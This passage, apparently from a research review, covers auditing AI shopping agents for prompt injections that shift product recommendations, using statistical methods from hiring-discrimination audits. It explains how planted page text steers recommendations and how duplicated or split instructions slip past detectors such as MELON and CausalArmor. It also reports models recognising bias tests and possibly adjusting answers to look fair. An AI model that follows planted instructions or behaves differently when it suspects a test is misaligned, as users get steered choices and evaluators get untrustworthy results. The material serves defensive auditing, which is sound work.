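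The 10% limit applies to the average over many such lists, so a particular list can be worse. It also applies to the flagged pages as a group, although a page that barely passed the threshold is more likely to be clean than one with a huge effect. Kline and Walters distinguish such cases by calculating a posterior probability of guilt for each employer. They show that the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed discriminator, the regulator should investigate when the probability of guilt exceeds 80%. At most 20% of the investigated employers would then be innocent on average, provided the regulator has estimated the spread correctly.

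### Where removing one page at a time fails

So far, each page's effect has been independent of the other pages. Suppose instead that pages A and B both carry an instruction to recommend the Alder, and either instruction alone is enough to shift the recommendation. Removing one page changes nothing because the other is still there, so a test that removes one page at a time would detect neither.

The opposite can also happen. If page A has half of an instruction and page B has the other half, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, so each page appears responsible for all 8 points.

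| Pages with their original text | Same instruction on both pages | Instruction split between the pages |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% |
| A only | 38% | 30% |
| B only | 38% | 30% |
| Both | 38% | 38% |

The investigator can also tell the two cases apart by starting with neutral versions of every page and restoring one original at a time. Restoring A alone adds 8 points if each page carries a full copy of the injected content, and nothing if each carries half. This takes about as much work as removing pages one by one, but the agent sees an unusual set of pages and may respond to them differently than it would to the originals.

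Shapley values, a method from game theory, average a page's effect over every order in which the pages could be added. In both columns of the table, each page gets 4 of the 8 points. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three AI agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out attribution gives each agent zero, while Shapley values give each a third of the total. An exact calculation for 20 pages would need results for more than a million combinations of pages, so in practice an investigator would have to sample them.

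Redundancy of this kind is common in ordinary documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long reports with text and charts. In their main test sample, about one question in five depended on a fact that the document repeated somewhere outside the location marked as correct. For questions that models had answered correctly, they then hid either one marked location or every known copy of the fact. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% of the answers stayed correct when the marked location was hidden, but only 53% did when every known copy was hidden. Across four models, the difference was 41 to 56 percentage points, although each figure is based on only 25 to 32 answers. The study covered facts that nobody had planted, but a repeated instruction could have the same effect, so that removing one copy leaves the agent's recommendation unchanged.

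Yuan and colleagues distinguish three easily confused questions: whether an answer needs a particular passage, whether it depends on the fact in that passage, and which copy of the fact the model used. Hiding one passage answers the first question and hiding every copy answers the second, but neither test shows which copy the model used. If the recommendation changes only when two pages are both hidden, an investigator can conclude that their shared instruction caused the shift, but not which page the agent followed.

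### Honest pages that look guilty

Removing a page can also implicate a legitimate source, such as the truthful recall report in the earlier example. More useful pages look more suspicious because removing them changes the recommendation more.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, isolated this problem in 24 matched cases. In one, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and either the user supplies her account number or the agent looks it up with a legitimate banking tool. The user has authorised the same transfer both times. The researchers removed the user's request and the outside text in turn, and scored how much each supported the transfer. Moving the number from the user to the tool made the transfer look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models.

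They also changed the recipient from Alice to Mallory, whom the user had not chosen. This raised the suspicion score too, so the score responds to attacks. But on average, the harmless change of source raised it more than the real violation did. A threshold high enough to clear every legitimate action missed most of the unauthorised ones.

The cases were artificial, but the same pattern appeared in ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's request was the main influence in 75% of the relevant decisions when the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 17% when the agent had to look it up. These percentages are rough because they come from only 29 decisions in total. A laptop recommendation should be an even harder case, because the user wants the agent to rely on what it reads.

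### Groups, rewrites and human readers

One remedy for masking is to remove similar pages together. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) groups passages with similar meanings, removes one group at a time, and generates each answer several times to average out the model's randomness. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, hiding automatically detected copies had 78% of the effect of hiding every copy the researchers had marked.

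Removing a larger group takes out more legitimate information along with the injection. When Yuan and colleagues hid every passage that contained a key phrase, the effect was at least as large, but they had to hide three times as much of the document. Grouping by similarity can also fail, because software that compares whole pages would probably separate two articles on different subjects even if both carried the same one-line instruction. It may help to group pages in other ways too, such as by website owner or by the product they favour.

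Comparing each page with a neutral rewrite that removes only its instructions would clear honest pages such as the recall report, as the claims-only comparison did. But the investigator doesn't yet know which pages, if any, contain an injection, so every page would need its own rewrite. A language model could rewrite all 1,000 pages, but it might follow an instruction instead of removing it, miss one phrased as a fact, or delete a genuine warning.

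A person should therefore read the flagged pages before anyone accuses their owners. At five minutes per page, the 13 pages flagged by the 0.1% test take about an hour, and the 65 flagged by the 5% test take more than five hours. The reader needs the exact text the agent received, including metadata and other text that browsers don't display. Mixing in unflagged pages without identifying them makes it harder for the reader to assume guilt. Even so, a reader may find only a glowing review and have no way to tell whether its author was honest.

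### Detectors that re-run the agent

Several security tools use a related idea while the agent is working. They rerun the agent with part of its input hidden or altered and check whether its behaviour changes. Their developers have focused on unauthorised actions, and the reported tests don't measure whether the tools would detect a small shift in recommendations.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time with the same outside content but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. If both runs make a similar tool call, the call probably came from the content, and MELON stops the agent. On a benchmark with 629 attack cases, this reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o from 51% to 1%. It roughly doubled the cost and raised false alarms on 9% of ordinary tasks. The tasks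 that raised false alarms all asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73% of them, the attack worked through the agent's written response, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON could not detect these because it compares only tool calls. Comparing the full responses instead raised the attack success rate from 1% to 17%, because the wording of the two responses can differ even when the same injection controls both.

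MELON's basic assumption also fits a recommendation shift poorly. MELON looks for behaviour that no longer depends on the user's request, but an agent that an injection has nudged towards the Alder is still answering the user's question about laptops. Without that question, it might not recommend a laptop at all.

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) runs its check only when the agent is about to take a privileged action, such as sending a message or changing a file. It removes the user's request and each piece of outside content in turn to measure how strongly each supports the action. If any content supports the action more strongly than the user's request does, the tool cleans that content and has the agent choose again. A smaller model does the scoring to save time. In a simulated shop where the attacker could read the conversation and adapt, the attack success rate with Gemini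 3 Pro fell from 89% to 4%.

The same comparison would miss the laptop injection. Removing the injected page lowers the chance of recommending the Alder from 38% to 30%, an influence of $\log(0.38/0.30) \approx 0.24$. If removing the user's request lowers that chance to 1%, the request's influence is $\log(0.38/0.01) \approx 3.6$, about 15 times as large, so the tool would not act on the page.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread an instruction across several pieces of content, but they argue that this is difficult because the influence of natural-language instructions tends to be concentrated in one place. They leave tests that remove several pieces at once to future work. Their argument applies to an instruction broken into weak fragments, but not to two complete copies, which can each be strong and still go undetected when the test removes only one piece at a time.

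*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) re-runs each tool call an agent proposes from the same history. The re-run keeps the user's request but weakens the outside content's power to direct the agent, while trying to preserve its information. AttriGuard blocks the original call if no sufficiently similar one appears. In tests on four models, fixed attacks never succeeded, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5. The defence roughly doubles token use. The study excludes attacks that work only through text, such as one that biases a paper review.

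AttriGuard did less well when Ahad and colleagues ran it on their matched cases. It blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Their cases relied on outside information much more than typical benchmark tasks do, which may explain the weaker results.

Two other tools have similar aims. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays the agent's next step after the agent receives a tool result, a retrieved document or a saved memory, without carrying out any action. It looks for content meant to control the agent, and it doesn't treat a factual claim as control merely because it mentions a possible action. *ActGuard* (2026) compares each proposed tool call with a short list of plausible next tools, then searches the outside content for text linked to that call. It has no unusual call to investigate if an injected page changes only the final recommendation.

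Extending these tools from actions to recommendations would require many more runs, because an agent can give different recommendations for the same task. Suppose an agent recommends the Alder, and a tool re-runs it once with the outside instructions neutralised. If the agent normally recommends the Alder 30% of the time on that task, the recommendation will disappear in 70% of such re-runs, whether or not the original page carried an injection. To tell whether it did, the tool would have to run both the original and neutralised versions hundreds of times before the user received an answer. That is practical for an investigation after the fact, but probably too slow and expensive for every laptop search.

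## When a yes-or-no choice misleads: the Heckman–Siegelman objection

The laptop audit records whether the agent picks the Alder, but not how close the decision was. An injection that only makes the agent's judgement more erratic can therefore raise the Alder's share, even though the agent rates it no higher on average. The same injection would lower the share of a stronger laptop. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this problem in 1993 in a critique of hiring audits, and it applies even to a very large study with perfectly matched applicants.

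### The objection step by step

Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, set out the argument again. It has five steps:

1. An employer judges how productive an applicant would be and makes an offer only if that judgement passes a threshold.
2. The judgement depends partly on things the researcher controls, such as the experience on a résumé, and partly on things the researcher doesn't control, such as reliability.
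3. Matching makes the controlled part equal for both groups. Suppose the uncontrolled part also has the same average in both.
4. The uncontrolled part may still vary more in one group, with more very good and very bad applicants.
5. The two groups then receive offers at different rates, even if the employer holds them to the same threshold.

The direction of the gap depends on the quality of the résumés. If they are weak, the more variable group does better, because an applicant needs unusually good uncontrolled characteristics to pass and that group has more people with them. If the résumés are strong, the more variable group does worse, because only unusually bad uncontrolled characteristics lead to rejection and that group has more people with those too. The researcher picks the quality level, which Heckman says is "rarely reported".

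Heckman applied this to audits with live testers in three American cities. In Chicago, employers treated both testers in a pair alike in 86% of audits, while only the white tester got the job in 9.6% and only the black tester in 4.5%. The corresponding figures were 75%, 19.1% and 5.8% in Washington, and 87%, 4.8% and 8.3% in Denver. Heckman argued that the chosen quality level could have produced this pattern without any discrimination. This was only a possibility, because nobody knew which group varied more or how the testers compared with ordinary applicants.

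Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, simulated employers who did not discriminate, with an uncontrolled part that varied 1.5 times as much for white applicants as for black ones. The simulations produced false gaps of up to about 10 percentage points in either direction, depending on the quality level.

Neumark suggests two ways that a trait employers can't see on paper could affect callbacks. Employers might guess at the missing information, with guesses that vary more for one group, or the missing traits might matter more at some firms than at others.

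### The same model for an agent

An agent's runs vary for a more obvious reason, since the model samples its words at random. Suppose the agent forms a hidden score for the target in each run and recommends it if the score passes a threshold, such as the score of the best rival. If the noise in the score follows a bell curve, the chance of a recommendation is

$$P(\text{recommends target}) = \Phi\left(\frac{q+\gamma}{\sigma}\right)$$

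Here $q$ is the target's average standing relative to the threshold, $\gamma$ is the push from the injection, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. In neutral runs, $\gamma = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$.

| Target | Neutral text | Injection adds a push ($\gamma = 0.3$) | Injection adds noise ($\sigma = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless ($q = -2.5$) | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
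| Weak ($q = -1$) | 15.9% | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Borderline ($q = 0$) | 50.0% | 61.8% | 50.0% |
| Strong ($q = 1$) | 84.1% | 90.3% | 74.8% |

Noise alone raises the weak target by about 9 points and lowers the strong one by about 9. The push helps every target, but a borderline target gains about 12 points and a hopeless one less than 1. An evaluator who tested only the hopeless target might report that the agent had resisted the injection, even though the push was just as strong as it was for the borderline target.

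The weak row is the hardest to interpret because the push and the noise give almost the same result. An audit of that target alone could not tell them apart, however many runs it had. The same is true of the Alder's rise from 30% to 38%, which at least three different injections could produce. The last column shows how each injection would affect a stronger laptop that the agent picks in 70% of neutral runs.

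| Effect of the injection | Alder | Stronger laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards the target ($\gamma = 0.22$, $\sigma = 1$) | 38% | 77% |
| More noise, no push ($\gamma = 0$, $\sigma = 1.72$) | 38% | 62% |
| Push away from the target, much more noise ($\gamma = -0.24$, $\sigma = 2.5$) | 38% | 55% |

In the last row, the injection actually lowers the agent's average opinion of the Alder, yet the Alder's share still rises.

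But noise can't explain every increase. An agent that guessed among three laptops would pick the Alder 33% of the time, not 50%. Noise alone could bring the Alder to 38% only if it mainly affected the agent's opinion of the Alder, or if one rival had no real chance of being picked.

What counts as noise depends on how the evaluator pools the runs. Żatuchin divides the variation in brand recommendations into random sampling, the phrasing of the question, differences between models, and changes in a model over time. In an audit that repeats one prompt on one fixed model, only the sampling variation remains. An audit that pools many tasks adds the differences between them, so an injection that reliably helps the target in some tasks and hurts it in others can look like noise. Repeating each task can distinguish this effect from noise, because the agent's answers to any single task would be fairly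 consistent.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark showed that researchers can separate the push from the noise if the applicants vary in quality. A given improvement in qualifications changes the outcome less when the decision is noisier. If better qualifications raise the callback rate less for one group, employers' judgements of that group may be noisier, and researchers can use the size of the difference to estimate how much noisier.

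Suppose an audit has one weak and one strong target, and the injection raises the weak target's rate from 16% to 32% and lowers the strong target's rate from 84% to 81%. The evaluator first converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, $z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{rate})$.

| | Weak target | Strong target | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Injected text | −0.47 | 0.87 | 1.33 |

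The targets are the same in both arms, so the shorter distance between them in the injected arm means the noise grew by a factor of 2.0/1.33, or 1.5. Multiplying the weak target's new position by 1.5 gives $q + \gamma = -0.7$. Since $q = -1$, the push $\gamma$ is 0.3. The injection shifts the agent towards the target but also makes its choices more erratic, and the added noise explains why the agent chose the strong target less often.

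The correction makes three assumptions:

- The decision follows a threshold rule.
- The noise has a known shape, usually a bell curve.
- At least some of the qualifications that affect the decision count equally for both groups.

Researchers can partly test the third assumption by varying several qualifications. If noise is the only reason that qualifications matter less for one group, they should all matter less by the same factor. Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption, because employers might discount every qualification of one group by the same proportion.

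Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, which suited it because they came in two quality levels and also varied in other ways. The estimated noise was 15% to 37% greater for African-American names, depending on the analysis, although chance could explain the difference. The correction increased the callback gap from 3.0 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. This suggests the original study understated the discrimination, but the corrected estimates have standard errors of about 4 points, compared with less than 1 for the uncorrected gap.

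### Ten studies re-examined

Neumark and Rich found ten field experiments, six on jobs and four on rental housing, with enough variation in quality to apply the correction. Before the correction, all 13 estimates from the job studies showed discrimination. Afterwards, only six did, while the other seven fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. All seven housing estimates remained significant.

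The table shows six of the 20 estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A noise ratio above 1 means more noise for the minority group, or for Malays in the Malaysian study.

| Applicants and country | Simple gap (points) | Corrected gap (points) | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern names, jobs in Sweden | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Chinese names, jobs in Canada | −5.3 (0.7) | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
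| Pakistani names, jobs in Canada | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Turkish names, jobs in Belgium | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Malay applicants, jobs in Malaysia | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| Moroccan names, housing in Spain | −13.3 (1.4) | −13.6 (1.8) | 0.91 |

The Pakistani estimate hardly moved and lost significance only because its standard error became nearly nine times as large. The Belgian and Malaysian results are more troubling for the original studies because the estimates changed sign. For Turkish applicants in Belgium, the corrected estimate is compatible with no discrimination. For Malays, the correction turned strong discrimination against them into discrimination in their favour. But the noise ratio of 0.11 implies that qualifications mattered about nine times as much for Malay applicants as for Chinese ones. That is hard to believe, so the correction's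 assumptions may fail in the Malaysian case, although the data passed the test of the third assumption.

Neumark and Rich suggest that the housing results held up because a landlord mainly wants to know whether a tenant can pay, and the applications gave that information. An employer has to guess about far more. If the same is true of agents, the objection should matter less when the pages give the agent complete specifications and more when it has to infer missing details.

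Ten studies are too few to show how much of the wider literature would survive. The researchers don't doubt that discrimination is real in many countries, but they argue that future job experiments should address the objection to be credible.

### What still holds for an agent

The 8-point shift stands despite the objection. The evaluator changed only the planted text, and the agent picked the Alder more often, so the text caused the increase. Neumark makes a similar distinction for hiring. Researchers can measure how a name changes callbacks at the tested quality level without strong assumptions, but they need the extra assumptions to say how the name changes the employer's opinion.

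Discrimination researchers usually care about the opinion, not the noise. Neumark treats the part of the gap that comes from noise as a by-product of the study, because real applicants vary in quality much more than the fictitious ones do. In an agent audit, the noise matters more directly. If planted text makes the agent recommend a poor laptop in 25% of runs instead of 16%, more users end up with a poor laptop, whether the text changed the agent's opinion or only added noise. A company that tests its customers' usual requests on the usual pages also tests realistic quality levels, so the average shift it measures is the one its customers would experience.

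An audit at a single quality level still leaves two questions open. One is whether the text steered the agent or made it erratic. The answer affects the choice of defence, because stripping out instructions might stop the steering but leave in the text that confuses the agent. It also matters when somebody accuses a seller of manipulation, because text that only confuses the agent would hurt the seller's own product if that product were strong.

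The other is how far the result extends to other targets. The stronger laptop in the earlier table gains 7 points if the injection pushes the agent toward its target, and loses 8 if it only adds noise. An audit of the Alder alone gives no reason to prefer one prediction to the other.

### Evidence that quality level matters for agents

Experiments with shopping models show how much the tested level can matter. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, offered three models one well-known skincare brand and nine invented ones. When all ten products had identical specifications, the models recommended the known brand in all 670 trials. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications in a head-to-head choice, the models chose the known brand less than 5% of the time. In another experiment, a rating advantage of about 0.075 stars was enough for an invented brand to win half the time.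 A researcher could therefore conclude that the brand name was decisive or that it hardly mattered, depending on whether the tested products were identical or unequal.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, made the quality level part of the measurement. They gave models pairs of closely matched headphones or coffee machines, added a promotional sentence to one product in each pair, and raised that product's price in steps, to as much as 26% above the original. For each sentence, they found the price premium at which the model picked the promoted product half the time.

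When GPT-4o chose between headphones at equal prices, six of the conditions won at least 95% of choices and so looked about equally strong, but the premiums they could support ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A notice about low stock won more choices at equal prices than describing buyers' satisfaction as a gain instead of a loss (95% compared with 72%), but it could support a smaller premium (1.6% compared with 22.3%).

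In the threshold model, if each percentage point of extra price lowers the product's standing by $\lambda$, a promoted product with a premium of $g$ wins with probability $\Phi((\gamma - \lambda g)/\sigma)$. This equals one half when $g = \gamma/\lambda$, whatever the value of $\sigma$. Noise flattens the curve but doesn't move its midpoint, so the premium at the halfway point measures the push without Neumark's correction.

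How often promotional text changes a model's choice depends on how sensitive the model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some promoted products at more than double the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two unpromoted products 44% of the time when the price difference was 10%. Buecheler and colleagues therefore also ran every model without promotional text to measure its ordinary response to price.

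Their results also cast doubt on the assumption that a qualification counts equally in both arms. Each extra percentage point of price lowered the log-odds that GPT-4o would choose a product by about 1.1 without promotional text, 0.3 with a strong claim of popularity, and 0.1 with the gain description. Neumark's correction would treat the popularity claim as nearly quadrupling the noise, but the claim may instead have reduced the weight GPT-4o gave to price. The popularity claim also supported a premium of 10% for one product pair and more than 26% for another, and pooling such different pairs by itself makes the estimated effect of price smaller.

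Text can also make the response steeper. When Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to it. An injected claim that price doesn't matter could have the opposite effect, and the correction would wrongly treat that effect as noise.

### Test weak, borderline and strong targets

An evaluator should run the audit with a weak target, a borderline one and a strong one, which the agent picks in roughly 15%, 50% and 85% of neutral runs. Wang, Wang and colleagues took a similar approach by making the target better than, comparable to or worse than its rivals. The evaluator can also use a single product and vary its price between pairs, as long as both runs in a pair use the same price.

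If all three targets gain, the injection is probably pushing the agent towards them. If the weak target gains, the strong one loses and the borderline one doesn't change, the injection is mostly adding noise. The borderline target is the most informative because symmetrical noise can't move it away from 50%. If its share rises, the push is positive, however much noise the injection added. It also needs fewer runs. If the two runs in a pair are otherwise independent, detecting a push of 0.3 takes about 280 pairs with the borderline target and about 2,640 with the weak one.

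A neutral rate of 50% doesn't guarantee that a target is borderline. In experiments by Buecheler and colleagues, a small Llama model picked the first product listed about 97% of the time. With the order balanced, every product won half its trials, yet almost no choice was close. The evaluator should check the neutral rate at each list position separately. A 50% rate pooled across tasks can also hide a mix of tasks the target always wins and tasks it always loses.

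A more direct solution is to record a score as well as the pick. The Heckman–Siegelman objection depends on the threshold, so it largely disappears if the outcome is a number. Neumark makes this point about studies of price quotes for cars and repairs. An evaluator could ask the agent to rate each laptop out of 100 and compare the ratings across many runs. A higher average for the Alder would indicate a push, and a wider spread would indicate noise. The evaluator should ask for the ratings after the recommendation so that the request can't change the choice, although the agent may then pick ratings that justify it.

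Ranks, such as the Alder's average place among the three laptops, give more information than picks but don't remove the problem. Ranks only run from first to third, so noise pulls every product's average towards second place, making weak products look better and strong ones look worse.

With token probabilities, an evaluator can detect small changes without thousands of runs, such as a hopeless target's rise from 0.6% to 1.4%. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) varied product quality over five levels and recorded the probabilities the models gave to the answers "A" and "B", not just their choices. The evaluator still needs several quality levels, because the probability for one target depends on both the push and the noise. The method also works best when a single token determines the decision, but an agent that browses may have settled on a laptop several pages before it writes its answer.

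## Whether the audit measures the agent or the test

Researchers have also run correspondence studies on language models, changing the name on an application and comparing the models' verdicts. The results differ on which group the models favour, sometimes for the same model. If the result depends on how the researcher asks the question, the same could be true of an injection audit, and an 8-point shift might reflect the test's design as much as the agent's behaviour.

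### Opposite results from similar audits

An early example, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024), tested eight models on real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. The researchers took the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants and made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, by changing names, pronouns and similar details. The models rated candidates from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They generally rated women moderately higher than men, and black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, this pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines.

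Gaebler and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other uses of the models, since some other studies found the opposite. They also point out that a correspondence study detects only the effect of the details it changes. A model that ignored names would pass, even if it marked applicants down for something else associated with their race. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. An injection audit likewise measures only the effect of the text that the evaluator changes.

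In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models for a yes-or-no decision on whether to give a candidate a phone interview, instead of a rating. They matched each of 6,006 real job postings with four pairs of invented candidates, 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a typically white name and the other a typically black name. Each model considered one candidate at a time. Here are five of the 14 results.

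| Model and release date | Said yes | Only the white name got a yes | Only the black name got a yes | Gap in favour of white names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 pairs | 443 pairs | 2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

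GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results would no longer be significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias reversed between model generations.

That conclusion depends on a single old model, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants. The two studies may have used different versions of it. They also differed in the jobs, the amount of information about each candidate and the form of the answer, and nobody has tested which of these differences reversed the result. The Heckman–Siegelman objection also applies, because GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91% of candidates. At such a high rate, a model whose answers merely varied more for candidates with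 black names would reject more of those candidates.

The GPT-oss-120b row shows why placebo pairs are useful. The model's two answers differed in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total, but the differences almost cancelled out. The model may have reacted to particular names, or its answers may have varied from one request to the next. The paper doesn't report results for pairs with two white names, which would show how often the answers differ when race stays the same, or for repeated requests with the same name, which would isolate the random variation.

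*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) varied the format within a single study. Lukk wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and had 14 models rate them one at a time, rank several side by side, or divide $10,000 among them. The models rated Asian claimants 0.05 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale, but ranked them 0.067 positions lower. Black claimants gained 0.09 points in the ratings and neither gained nor lost in the rankings.

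These effects are tiny. The reason for a claimant's hardship had a much larger effect, and in the same direction in every format. For example, claimants whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more on average than those who had brought it on themselves. So small effects may be the most likely to reverse when the format changes. A 50-point shift from an injection would probably appear in any reasonable format, but an evaluator who finds a 3-point shift should check whether it also appears in another format.

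### A test of the reversal

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles from each field, presented each under 40 names, and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated a single profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four profiles with ties allowed.

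The researchers built four kinds of ranking:

| | Four copies of one profile | Four profiles of different quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Names signal different races** | Transparent | Disguised |
| **Names signal the same race and gender** | Only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | Placebo |

In the disguised rankings, the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. No single ranking looked like a test of racial bias, but they could still estimate the effect of race from the whole set.

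Vohra and Ravikiran compared black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in three fields and three formats. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half the advantage Lukk found. The first set of hiring rankings was too small to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found, so they added 600 more rankings per model. An equivalence test then ruled out a penalty of that size for black applicants. The lending and triage rankings remained too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large.

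They also gave Lukk's original requests to their five models. The estimates had the same signs as Lukk's, but chance could explain both. The reversal may therefore depend on something about the aid requests. It may also depend on making models put the claimants in a strict order, which Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately avoided.

Their results don't fully support their title. In these three fields, the verdict stayed the same when the format changed and when the models answered through a tool call instead of text. List position, which also influences shopping agents, had the largest effect they measured. First-listed candidates gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. But the margin of error was too wide to establish that position mattered more.

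### Identical candidates and recognisable tests

The transparent rankings are the stronger evidence that the test can determine the result. The models tied the candidates in every one, so these rankings don't show what the models would do when the candidates differ. Lukk had similarly found that when requests for money differed only in the claimant's race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between white and other claimants grew from $36 to $121.

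Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. Models might recognise a bias test and try to look fair. They might have learned to split equally from similar tests in their training data, without working out the purpose of this one. Or equal treatment might be the right answer when nothing relevant differs.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's other rankings, the models also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so ties are not specific to race. By contrast, Lukk's models rarely split the money equally between requests that differed only in the reason for the hardship, which is relevant to who should get help. Both results fit the third explanation. However, Vohra and Ravikiran's models described the hobby comparisons as bias tests just as often as the racial ones, so recognition could still have contributed to the ties.

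To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. One version of the question listed possible purposes, including a test of fairness, and the other had the model answer in its own words.

| Ranking | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Volunteered that it was a bias test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 100% | 89% |
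| Only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

When shown the list, models identified the test 70% of the time, but they gave the same answer for 74% of the placebo rankings, which contained no racial contrast. The list itself apparently prompted the answer, so the 2% figure is a better guide to how often models recognized the test. That figure may be too low, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Both questions also came after the ranking, so they don't show whether the model was thinking about a test when it ranked the candidates.

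### An error inside the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded their instructions to see whether that changed the hiring ratings. With one rewording, black applicants appeared to do much worse, with an estimated effect of −0.32. The cause was an error in the schedule that assigned names to applications. It rotated through the names in a cycle whose length shared a common factor with the number of applications, so each application kept receiving names from the same groups. The applications that received black names were weaker, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those that received white names. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01.

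An injection audit could easily make this mistake. Suppose an evaluator goes through 12 shopping tasks in order several times, alternating between injected and neutral text. Because 12 is even, the odd-numbered tasks always get the injected text and the even-numbered tasks always get the neutral text. If the target happens to be stronger in the odd-numbered tasks, the audit will find a shift that more passes won't remove. Running both versions of every task prevents this, but the evaluator should recount the tasks in each arm after dropping failed runs or selecting a subset.

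### Checks for an injection audit

If each run of an injection audit contains only one version of the page, the agent doesn't see the two versions side by side, which would be the most obvious sign of a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a single application and asked about its purpose, none volunteered that it was a bias test. But an agent may still suspect a test if, for example, the shop has only eight products or the planted paragraph doesn't suit its page. The evaluator can disguise the audit by varying the products, layouts and requests from pair to pair, and by planting the text where an outsider could have written it. Within each pair, everything except the planted text still has to match.

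After each injected, neutral or placebo run, the evaluator should ask the agent in a separate session what it thought the task was for, using the same open question each time. If 60% of the injected runs but only 18% of the placebo runs looked like tests to the agent, the planted text is probably revealing the audit. If the injected figure were 20% instead, the planted text would probably not be the cause.

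Placebo pairs show whether an audit finds shifts that aren't there. The evaluator can test whether it misses real ones by planting a shift of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with disparities in their triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

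The audit clearly detected the two larger planted disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The researchers acknowledge that the effects they were arguing about were in the smaller range. The planted disparities therefore show that the method works in principle, but conclusions about effects that small have to rest on the equivalence tests.

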